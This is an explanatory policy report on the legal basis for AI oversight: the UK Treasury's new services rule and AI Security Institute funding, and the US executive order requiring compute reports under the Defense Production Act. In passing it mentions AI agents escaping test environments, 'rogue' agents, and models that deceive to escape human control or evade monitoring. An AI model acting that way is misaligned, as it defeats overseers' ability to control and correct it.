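### The 1932 Concordat and the new services rule

The Treasury's rule grew out of a dispute with MPs that lasted about seventy years. In the mid-nineteenth century, governments paid for some activities out of the Contingencies Fund, a reserve for urgent payments, without obtaining specific powers. The Public Accounts Committee, which the Commons set up in the early 1860s to examine government accounts, soon objected. It wanted ministers to use the fund only for urgent needs during the year and to put all continuing spending through the Estimates.

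By 1885 the committee had decided that an Estimate could be inadequate too, and it complained that governments were using the annual vote to override the terms of existing Acts. In 1908 it accepted that Parliament was free to do this but wanted it to happen as rarely as possible, and only in a temporary emergency. It returned to the subject in 1930 and 1932 after finding several more cases.

The exchange of 1932 became known as the Concordat. The committee held that a specific statute should define a department's powers and duties if the department is to exercise continuing functions, especially where those functions might create financial liabilities beyond the current year. It allowed for "certain recognised exceptions". The Treasury replied that practice should normally follow this view and that it would "continue to aim at the observance of this principle". It also insisted that the government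 keep some discretion to ask Parliament for money on the authority of the annual vote alone.

The committee had good reason to want more than an appropriation. An Appropriation Act sets how much a department may spend and roughly on what, but not what a new body may do, who appoints its head or how anyone can challenge its decisions. But words such as "normally" and "aim" left the Treasury plenty of discretion, and the Concordat is a non-statutory undertaking to a parliamentary committee, so a developer that objected to AISI would have little prospect of enforcing it in court.

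HM Treasury describes the new services rule as a specific expression of the Concordat. A service is new if Parliament would normally expect to pass legislation authorising it but has not yet done so. A change to how an existing service works can also count. For most significant policies that ministers intend to last, the department may not spend anything on delivery until an Act has received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval.

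Some spending may rest on the Supply and Appropriation Act alone. This includes routine administration, such as salaries, rent and contracts for goods and services, and spending under prerogative powers, such as defence and treaty obligations. The Treasury also allows an exception for activities that last no more than two years in total, such as a pilot study, or cost no more than £2.75 million a year. In a 2025 letter to accounting officers, HM Treasury said it had raised the financial limit to reflect inflation.

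The department needs to meet only one of the limits, but it must also have the Treasury's explicit consent. No specific legislation on the matter can be before Parliament, and the activity must comply with existing statutory restrictions. The department should also alert Parliament with a note in the Estimate.

HM Treasury does not let departments use the two-year exception to start permanent schemes before legislation is in place. Suppose a department launches a permanent scheme to collect reports on large AI training runs, at a cost of £10 million a year, and plans to introduce a bill eighteen months later. The scheme would not qualify even on its first day, because ministers never intended it to end within two years. For a new public body, the necessary powers must also exist in legislation before a department establishes it.

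### AISI's budget and the basis for its spending

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, 24 times the limit for modest spending. It is three years old, or more than three and a half counting the taskforce that preceded it. The institute also advertises "long-term resourcing commitments", which a temporary project would be unlikely to have. Its funding is still growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that John Healey announced an additional £120 million in October without giving the number of years it would cover. The institute is too expensive and too old to qualify for the exception, so its spending must have another basis.

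Ministers could argue that most of AISI's spending is routine administration. AISI is only a division of a department, so the requirement to legislate before setting up a new public body does not obviously apply. It has more than 100 technical staff, whose salaries are ordinary employment costs. Departments regularly create and close teams without an Act of Parliament.

Departments do nearly everything by paying salaries, rent and contractors. If all such spending counted as administration, ministers could deliver almost any new service through civil servants, and the Concordat would restrict very little. HM Treasury gives paying a new grant as an example of a new service that goes well beyond preparatory work, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. The administration argument is therefore convincing for AISI's payroll but weak for its grants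 to outside researchers.

National defence covers another part of the work. Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee that the institute's new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Research into whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon has a plausible link to the defence of the realm. Fraud, however serious, is an ordinary police matter, and AISI's work on technical standards for AI is even further from the prerogative. Defence is therefore unlikely to account for the whole £66 million.

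The most natural statutory basis for AISI's spending is section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets ministers pay for scientific research and for spreading its results. Testing models, studying how safeguards fail, publishing the findings and awarding grants all seem to fall within it. If AISI relies on this section, much of its spending does not need the exception for modest or temporary activities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. This emergency planning is more operational and harder to describe as research.

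Neither DSIT's Estimates memorandum nor the Treasury's October announcement identifies the legal power used to fund AISI. DSIT classes research and development as capital spending, so a breakdown of AISI's budget might help to identify the power, but the memorandum does not include one. Most likely, the government relies on section 5 of the 1965 Act for the research and grants, and treats the rest as ordinary administration. That would probably make the spending lawful, but it would satisfy the Concordat less well. The committee in 1932 had asked for a statute that names the body and defines its duties, and the 1965 Act does neither for AISI. Ministers could clear up the uncertainty by adding a sentence on the legal basis to the next Estimate.

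The same question arises for the newer National Agentic Security Unit. The 2026 Budget included £40 million for it to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That is far above the modest limit unless ministers spread it over about fifteen years. They could not easily call the unit a temporary pilot either, because the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which has a clause on gathering information about such incidents, was already before Parliament. If the unit is a team of civil servants inside an existing department, ministers can argue, as they can for AISI, that it is routine administration. A separate organisation with powers to investigate companies would need an Act first.

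### Preparing for an AI regulator

If the government accepted the business committee's proposal and introduced a bill to create an AI regulator with power to pause dangerous training runs, officials would want the regulator to open soon after the Act passed. How much they could do beforehand would depend on the bill's stage. The important stage is second reading in the Commons, when MPs debate and vote on a bill's principle before examining its details.

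The table applies the Treasury's rules to such a regulator.

| Activity | Before Commons second reading | Between second reading and Royal Assent | After Royal Assent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team, scoping studies, pilots to help choose a policy | Allowed from existing funds | Allowed from existing funds | Allowed |
| Renting offices, buying or designing major IT systems | Not normally allowed | Only with an advance from the Contingencies Fund | Allowed |
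| Recruiting inspectors and scientists for the regulator | Not normally allowed | Only with an advance | Allowed |
| Appointing the chief executive and board | Not normally allowed | In rare cases, with an advance, and cancelled if the bill fails | Allowed |
| Demanding records or fining developers | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed once those sections are in force |

Hiring consultants can count as either policy design or implementation. Before Royal Assent, a department may hire them to help choose between policy options or estimate how many inspectors a regulator would need, but not normally to prepare the regulator for opening. For example, a firm could compare three possible systems for receiving compute reports as part of policy design, but building the chosen system would be implementation.

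To go further, the department can ask to borrow from the Contingencies Fund and repay the money from its next Estimate. HM Treasury sets four conditions:

- The spending must be urgent and in the public interest, with benefits that outweigh the convention of waiting for Parliament.
- The bill must have passed second reading in the Commons.
- It must be certain, or virtually certain, to become law in the near future with no substantive change, usually within the financial year.
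- The department must explain to Parliament what it is doing, why, and when the spending will be on a normal footing.

Under looser wording in an annex to the same handbook, the bill need only have "reached" second reading, and Royal Assent should preferably follow within a year. The difference would matter if MPs adjourned the debate or voted the bill down, and a cautious accounting officer would follow the stricter wording. The annex limits urgency to cases where waiting would waste money, permanently lose savings or cause other public harm, and political pressure does not count.

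An AI regulator would have a better claim to urgency than most new bodies. If AI agents were already breaking out of test environments, a year's delay in hiring inspectors could do harm. The third condition would be harder for ministers to meet, because developers, campaigners and the US government would all have views on the bill, and peers might rewrite its central powers.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows how much a bill can change after second reading. Ministers tabled its clause on AI agents in the Lords, long after MPs had approved the bill in principle. Miller notes that many people thought ministers added it because of OpenAI's escaped agents. If the Cabinet Office had then wanted an advance to build a system for collecting reports under the clause, it could have cited the bill's second reading, even though MPs had not seen the clause when they voted. The requirement for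 near certainty is the better safeguard here, because the department could not have met it while the Lords were still deciding what the clause should cover.

A government in a hurry can instead pass a paving bill, a short bill that authorises spending before the main bill is ready. HM Treasury gives the example of employing consultants to design a regulatory system. A paving bill for an AI regulator might let ministers recruit a shadow team and build a secure reporting system, while leaving the power to stop training runs for the main Act. Parliament would vote on the early spending, but MPs might use the debate to argue about the whole regulator, which would use up much of the time saved.

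A backbencher's bill does not allow the government to start spending early in this way. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support Alex Sobel's bill, so it was not virtually certain to pass. Only ministers can propose legislation to spend public money, and a bill that creates a new charge on public funds also needs a money resolution, a separate Commons vote on its cost. Sobel's bill might still obstruct some small projects, because the modest-spending exception applies only if no specific legislation on the matter is before Parliament, and HM Treasury does not limit this condition to government bills. Read literally, the condition would let a backbencher block a £2 million pilot of compute reporting by introducing a bill on the same subject. The Treasury would probably resist that reading, since it would let any MP interfere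 with small projects.

Royal Assent alone would not fund the regulator. If Parliament created it in May, the spring advance would not cover it, because the advance is for existing services approved before 31 March. The regulator would have to wait for the July Appropriation Act or borrow from the Contingencies Fund until then. It would also need Treasury consent for its larger contracts, as AISI does now.

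### Ministerial directions and audit

An accounting officer who believes that a plan breaks these rules cannot simply refuse to carry it out, and instead asks the minister for written instructions, known as a ministerial direction. Once the minister gives one, the official carries out the policy and sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office and normally tells the Public Accounts Committee. The department also has to disclose the direction. Responsibility then lies with the minister, who may have to explain to MPs why the government overruled the official.

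A minister can direct officials to spend money over their objections, but the direction does not give the government legal power to spend it. In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the accounting officer for Britain's overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia because it was poor value. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, directed him to proceed. Three years later the High Court ruled the aid unlawful because the Act governing it allowed ministers to fund development, and the project was too economically unsound to qualify. If a minister directed officials to fund an AI inspectorate with no legal basis, the officials would be protected from blame, but a court could still stop the spending.

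Audit is the other means of enforcement. The Comptroller and Auditor General examines each department's accounts every year and checks whether Parliament authorised its spending. If it did not, the auditor can say so publicly by qualifying the accounts, and the Public Accounts Committee can question the accounting officer at a hearing. The auditor may also investigate value for money but may not question the merits of a policy. The auditor could therefore examine whether AISI had authority for its grants and whether it bought computing time at a sensible price, but not whether Britain should be testing AI models.

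These checks mostly come after the department has spent the money. Spending without Treasury consent is irregular, but the Treasury can approve it afterwards if it would have agreed in the first place and the department is taking steps to prevent a repeat. If an Act requires Treasury consent, spending without it is unlawful, and later approval cannot make it lawful.

The larger weakness is that the Treasury enforces the new services rule while also deciding which new activities to fund. An accounting officer worried about the basis for AISI's grants would raise it with the Treasury, which has just announced £120 million more for the institute. This does not make the spending improper, but only the auditor and the Public Accounts Committee can check it with any independence from ministers, and neither is likely to prioritise a well-regarded body that costs £66 million a year.

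### The Lords committee's criticism

In *The Pre-emption of Parliament* (2013), the House of Lords Constitution Committee objected to the phrase "Ram doctrine" and pointed out that the second-reading test was the Treasury's own practice, which Parliament had never endorsed. The test also does not depend on the Lords, where governments often lack a majority and bills change a good deal, so a department can satisfy it before peers have seen the bill.

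The committee also objected that the test leaves a large gap. It governs early spending on a new service, so it does not apply when ministers use their existing powers to reorganise old bodies in anticipation of a new law. In 2011, for example, ministers grouped local NHS bodies called primary care trusts into clusters while Parliament was still considering the bill to abolish them. By the time the Act passed in March 2012, managers had moved jobs and offices had merged. Parliament had remained free to reject the bill, but rebuilding the old system would have been expensive.

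The government kept the test, arguing that MPs who approve the principle of a bill at second reading have given ministers some reason to expect that it will pass. Its case also relies on openness. Before releasing money from the Contingencies Fund, the Treasury requires at least a written statement to Parliament giving the amounts and timing, and prefers ministers to explain the plan in the chamber as well. It also publishes a list of such cases at the end of each session. The Treasury still tells departments that ministers may generally do anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit, which is close to the idea the committee had criticised.

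Openness is a reasonable answer for a new regulator, because Parliament would have a bill to debate and a statement to question. It does much less for AISI, which has never had a bill. When Andy Burnham broke up the science department in 2026, AISI changed hands without a second reading. Peers could only put an urgent question to ministers about what would happen to science and technology funding in the meantime. According to Computer Weekly, Lord Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum.

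The gap could matter more if ministers decided to legislate. They could double AISI's staff, ask them to draft testing standards for the future regulator, and invite developers to follow the standards voluntarily while the bill was being prepared. The Treasury could treat the salaries as routine administration and the standards as research. The department would then not need the Contingencies Fund, and the second-reading test would not apply.

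## The 2023 US order that made developers report large training runs

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered AI developers to report their largest training runs, a step British ministers have so far avoided. Congress had passed no Act on the subject. Biden relied on a repurposed statute, meaning an existing Act that a government applies to AI although the legislature passed it for something else. He used the Defense Production Act, which dates from September 1950, when the United States was mobilising its industry for the Korean War. His administration also set up a US institute to test models by agreement, but reporting was compulsory, and a company that deliberately failed to report would have risked prosecution.

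### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) whose abilities could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could find and exploit software flaws across many targets, escape human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological or other weapons.

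Each company had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attack. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what it had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on these tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself, so a company that had run none had no results to report. Section 4.2 did not bar a developer from releasing a model with alarming results.

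The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

The Commerce Department could set the technical thresholds and update them regularly. Until it did so, the order used these figures:

- For most models, the threshold was 10^26 operations in training.
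- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, it was 10^23.
- For clusters, it was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits a second.

The interim thresholds applied to "any model" that exceeded them, so a company could tell whether it had to report without first deciding whether its model was dangerous.

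A different part of the section covered foreign developers who rented American computers. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Biden based this requirement on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president control dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. His message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, tied these duties to an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity. IEEPA could not easily be applied to an American company training a model on its own computers, so the main reporting duty needed another legal basis.

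### The arithmetic of the thresholds

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the estimate counts only those.

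The figure of six counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Biden's order did not say whether to count them that way, so a developer could have counted the pair as one, halved its total, and concluded that it had nothing to report.

A cluster would need just under 44,500 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are in wide use in 2026, to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At peak speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real clusters are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The table therefore uses 40% of peak speed, a realistic figure for a large training run.

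| B200 chips | Reportable as a cluster? | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 3.5 years | 31 hours |
| 10,000 | No | 129 days | 3 hours |
| 44,500 | Yes | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 100,000 | Yes | 13 days | 19 minutes |

A developer with 10,000 chips would be far below the cluster threshold but could still train a reportable model in about four months. Much smaller organisations could reach the biological threshold, since a thousand chips could pass it in a day and a half. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about ten times the threshold amount of computation.

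The order also did not specify the numerical precision for measuring a cluster's peak speed. A B200 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and at 8-bit precision a cluster of about 22,200 chips would be reportable.

### Why the order needed a statute

An executive order instructs the President's own officials, so Biden needed authority from the Constitution or an Act of Congress to bind private companies. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court found that neither the Constitution nor any Act of Congress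 authorized the seizure. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but the government had not used that power because it considered the procedure too slow for the crisis.

Lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- When the President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, his power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate.
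- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he can rely only on his own, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the answer may depend on circumstances.
- When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only if Congress had no right to control the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had chosen other ways of dealing with labor disputes. Biden claimed that his order belonged in the first. If the Defense Production Act covered reports on AI training, a challenger would have had to show that the Act itself was unconstitutional, at least as Biden applied it. If it did not, Biden would have had only his own constitutional powers, which had not been enough for Truman to seize steel mills in wartime. The order's reporting duty therefore depended almost entirely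 on one section of the Act.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

That section is 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as section 4555 of title 50. It lets the President obtain information, require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from "any person". He may do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he judges necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

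Unlike Britain's Statistics of Trade Act 1947, section 705 has no list of permitted topics. Its limits are mostly procedural. The President must issue regulations requiring officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and to confirm that no government agency already has adequate data. Officials must keep a company's answers secret if it asks, unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.

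Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, which is still trivial for a developer of frontier models. The threat of prison for an executive matters more, as does the government's ability to ask a federal judge for an order enforcing the Act. A company that disobeys such an order is in contempt of court.

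The Paperwork Reduction Act also bars penalties for ignoring a federal request for information unless the request carries a valid control number from the White House budget office. Commerce did not need a new number because it used one it already held for surveys of defence industries. Existing staff could run the scheme, so Congress did not have to vote money specifically for AI reports.

### Whether AI reports served the national defence

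The hardest legal question was whether reports on commercial AI models helped administer an Act about defence production. The Commerce Department gave its fullest answer in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Act's definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". Commerce noted that manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software. It wanted to know how many American companies were building the most capable models, so that the government could step in if defence manufacturers might be unable to get the models they needed. It wanted test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on.

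This argument is respectable, because a government that may ask how much aluminium or how many ball bearings its factories can produce should be able to ask the same about a new component of its weapons. Commerce could also point to its long practice of surveying companies, often for the armed forces or NASA, about their finances, supply chains, research and staff. In 2011 it used the power to question telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment in their networks and about security incidents, which is fairly close to asking an AI laboratory how it protects its models.

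Other powers in the Act are far more intrusive. The President can make a company fill defence orders before its other customers' orders, and can use public money to expand production. Courts have traditionally been lenient when an agency demands only information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a demand for reports is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

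Commerce gave another reason, which fits the Act less well. It said the government needed to know about any dangerous capabilities developers had found so that it could prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state groups using the models to develop weapons. This reason concerns the models' danger to the public, not their use by defence manufacturers. Commerce tried to connect the two by saying the information would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter these dangers. But almost any dangerous product could require some defence against it, so by that reasoning section 705 would let the President demand safety tests from most of the chemical and software industries.

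Critics objected to stretching the Act this way. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, traced the order to broad worries about social harms, including discrimination and job losses, and noted that section 4.2 took its authority from a Cold War law. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned a limited wartime tool into a general one for economic intervention by continually expanding the meaning of national defence. Long use therefore gives the government's case only limited support, and the court in *Entick v Carrington* rejected it as a defence for the King's messengers.

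Another weak point was that the duty had no end date. The 2003 sentence refers to "industry studies", which normally end, but Commerce planned an "ongoing assessment". Commerce could have answered that the sentence only gives an example of a broader power, and that governments routinely run annual or quarterly surveys. A judge might well have accepted this for basic facts, such as the location of clusters or the number of planned training runs. The duty to hand over results from biological weapons tests every few months would have been harder to defend as a study of industrial capacity.

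### Major questions and compelled speech

Opponents could also have used the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The agency relied on a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act that let it identify the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance, especially one with little precedent, must show clear authorisation from Congress rather than rely on broad or ambiguous wording.

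AI has great economic and political significance, and Congress had debated bills on it without passing a general law. A challenger could have argued that Biden was trying to regulate a new field with words that Congress wrote for munitions factories. However, courts applying the major questions doctrine look at the power the government claims, and a duty to report is much smaller than a plan to reshape the electricity industry. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Section 705 also expressly mentions requiring reports. The doctrine would have been a serious obstacle if Commerce had tried to use the same section to stop a training run.

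In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA did not let the President impose tariffs. The government had relied on his power to "regulate" imports. Three of the six justices in the majority used the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The decision came too late to affect Biden's order, but it would make a future president more cautious about basing a large AI programme on general words in an emergency statute. A similar reporting duty would be easier to defend than the tariffs were, because the power to require reports is in the statutory text and the dispute would be over which subjects it covers.

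The First Amendment's protection of free speech can also limit what the government makes people say. Courts usually allow rules requiring businesses to disclose plain facts, such as food ingredients, but are stricter when a company must give an opinion on a contested subject. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online companies to assess, in reports to the state, whether their services could expose children to harmful material.

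Describing how a company has made its model safer involves more judgment than reporting plain facts such as the number of operations in a training run or the address of a cluster, and an AI developer could have compared such descriptions with the Californian reports. The comparison is imperfect because the federal scheme mainly required the results of tests that companies had already run, kept the answers confidential and did not require anyone to judge whether lawful speech was harmful. This was probably the weakest objection to the compute threshold itself, but it was stronger against open-ended questions about risk.

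No court ruled on these arguments. Only a few large companies had reports to file, and several of them had already promised the White House that they would test their models and share safety information. They had little reason to sue a government that was also a customer and regulated their exports.

### From the first survey to revocation

Commerce collected the first reports through a mandatory survey. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Section 705's confidentiality rule covered the answers, so outsiders have had little chance to judge how useful they were.

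A one-off survey could not give the government information "on an ongoing basis", as the order required. On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs both export controls and defence-industry surveys, proposed a permanent system. It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
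2. The bureau would send the company detailed questions, which it would have to answer within 30 days.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to reply to requests for clarification.
4. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop writing.

The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. It raised the minimum network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some slower systems. But it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a developer could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. The bureau moved biological models to a separate survey.

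The bureau also allowed itself to ask for "other information" about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. The Federal Register notice attributes this category to section 4.2 of Biden's order, but the order's list ends with red-team results and safety measures. The category would have let officials ask about unexpected dangers as they appeared. It would also have given a company its best grounds for arguing that the demand was too indefinite or had little to do with defence production.

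The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. The Republican Party had promised in its election platform that summer to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump won the presidency in November. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce had not issued a final rule, so quarterly reporting never began. The compulsory scheme lasted less than 15 months and produced one known survey.

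Trump ended the scheme without a vote in Congress, and a president could restore it the same way. Commerce holds its survey powers under an order that President Barack Obama signed in 2012. Trump cancelled Biden's instruction to use those powers on AI but left the powers in place. A future Commerce Secretary could send developers a similar survey within weeks, as long as the Defense Production Act remained in force.

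### The Act's expiry date

Congress has never made the whole Defense Production Act permanent. It renews the main powers for a few years at a time, and they were due to expire at the end of September 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a stopgap funding Act. According to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), this Act also extended various expiring programmes and powers until 11 December. It is not confirmed whether the Defense Production Act's powers were among them.

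The administration was still using money under the Act after the deadline, so Congress probably renewed it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on 22 October that the latest payment was for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The payment doesn't prove that the Act was renewed, because the government can sometimes pay out money it committed before a power expired. Even if Congress did renew the Act, the extension may last only until 11 December. Lawmakers then have to choose between full-year funding, another temporary extension and a mixture of the two, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

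The power to demand information might survive a lapse of the Act. Section 705 applies while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter", so on its face a president could still require reports until late September 2028. A company could object that section 705 is itself among the provisions that expire, as a note in the U.S. Code indicates. It could also object that the information must still help to enforce or administer the Act, which would be difficult to show once the Act's main powers had lapsed. The two-year period seems better suited to investigating old violations than to starting a new programme on AI.

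### How the 10^26 threshold aged

Training compute was a sensible basis for the reporting threshold in 2023. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserved closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and officials can quantify it. When Commerce proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, the threshold of 10^26 operations was above all or virtually all models in use. It was meant to cover the next generation of models without burdening other developers.

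In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds, writing on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Others expected a fixed threshold to cover more companies as computing became cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

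The opposite problem, capable models falling below the threshold, appeared first. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If Biden's order had still been in force with its original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its new models based on their training compute.

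In the discussion on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a page on the forum LessWrong, users noted that Anthropic's number included reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving feedback. Commerce's 2024 definition of training also included this stage. One commenter pointed out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations, in which case the threshold would still have covered some of the most important ones.

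Kaplan attributes the efficiency to better algorithms. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same level of ability. After three years, a model that would once have taken 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. Officials would have to lower the threshold every year to keep catching models of that ability, but they might have to raise it to keep the number of reporting companies small, because chips are also getting faster.

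Reinforcement learning makes the choice of measure harder still. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. These results show that a measure taken early in training can rank models in the wrong order. However, they compare prediction rather than compute, and Radar Digital notes that the two companies measured prediction on different data.

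The cluster threshold became outdated more predictably. When xAI's Colossus 1 data centre opened in 2024, it was the world's largest AI cluster and was almost exactly at the threshold, with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that each had a peak of just under 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in June 2026 that the record had doubled every seven months since then, a roughly ninefold increase in 22 months. The threshold would therefore now cover many ordinary sites.

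Biden's order addressed this by telling Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. But Commerce kept the threshold at 10^26 operations in 2024, and the order was revoked before that number became badly out of date.

Changing the compute threshold would not have dealt with models that become more capable without more compute. Kaplan proposes that independent evaluators with access to companies' internal processes assess what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI. These are better signs of danger than a count of operations, but they are much harder to obtain under section 705, which supports questions about the capacity of defence industries more clearly than it supports placing inspectors inside an AI laboratory.

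## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she would establish a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. Two days earlier, President Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs. The institute, by contrast, would test models by agreement with developers, and Congress had not passed an Act to create it. Compulsory reporting ended when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute survived because its authority came from Acts that already governed NIST.

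Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The name changed again in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Neither change needed a vote in Congress. The official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the bills and agreements about it still use CAISI.

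### The statutes behind CAISI

Congress passed NIST's founding Act in 1901, creating the National Bureau of Standards to keep the country's weights and measures accurate. As amended, the Act authorizes the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to help industry develop methods of measurement, to sign contracts and to take other steps that serve the Act's purposes (15 U.S.C. 272). Testing how well an AI model can write malware is a measurement problem in this sense.

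The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section to NIST's founding statute (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) that directs NIST to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI and lets it fund research on measuring AI systems. A 2022 amendment lets the director set up testbeds to study how such systems fail or come under attack. CAISI therefore depends much less on a statute written for another purpose than Biden's reporting duty did. But none of these provisions requires a developer to hand over a model.

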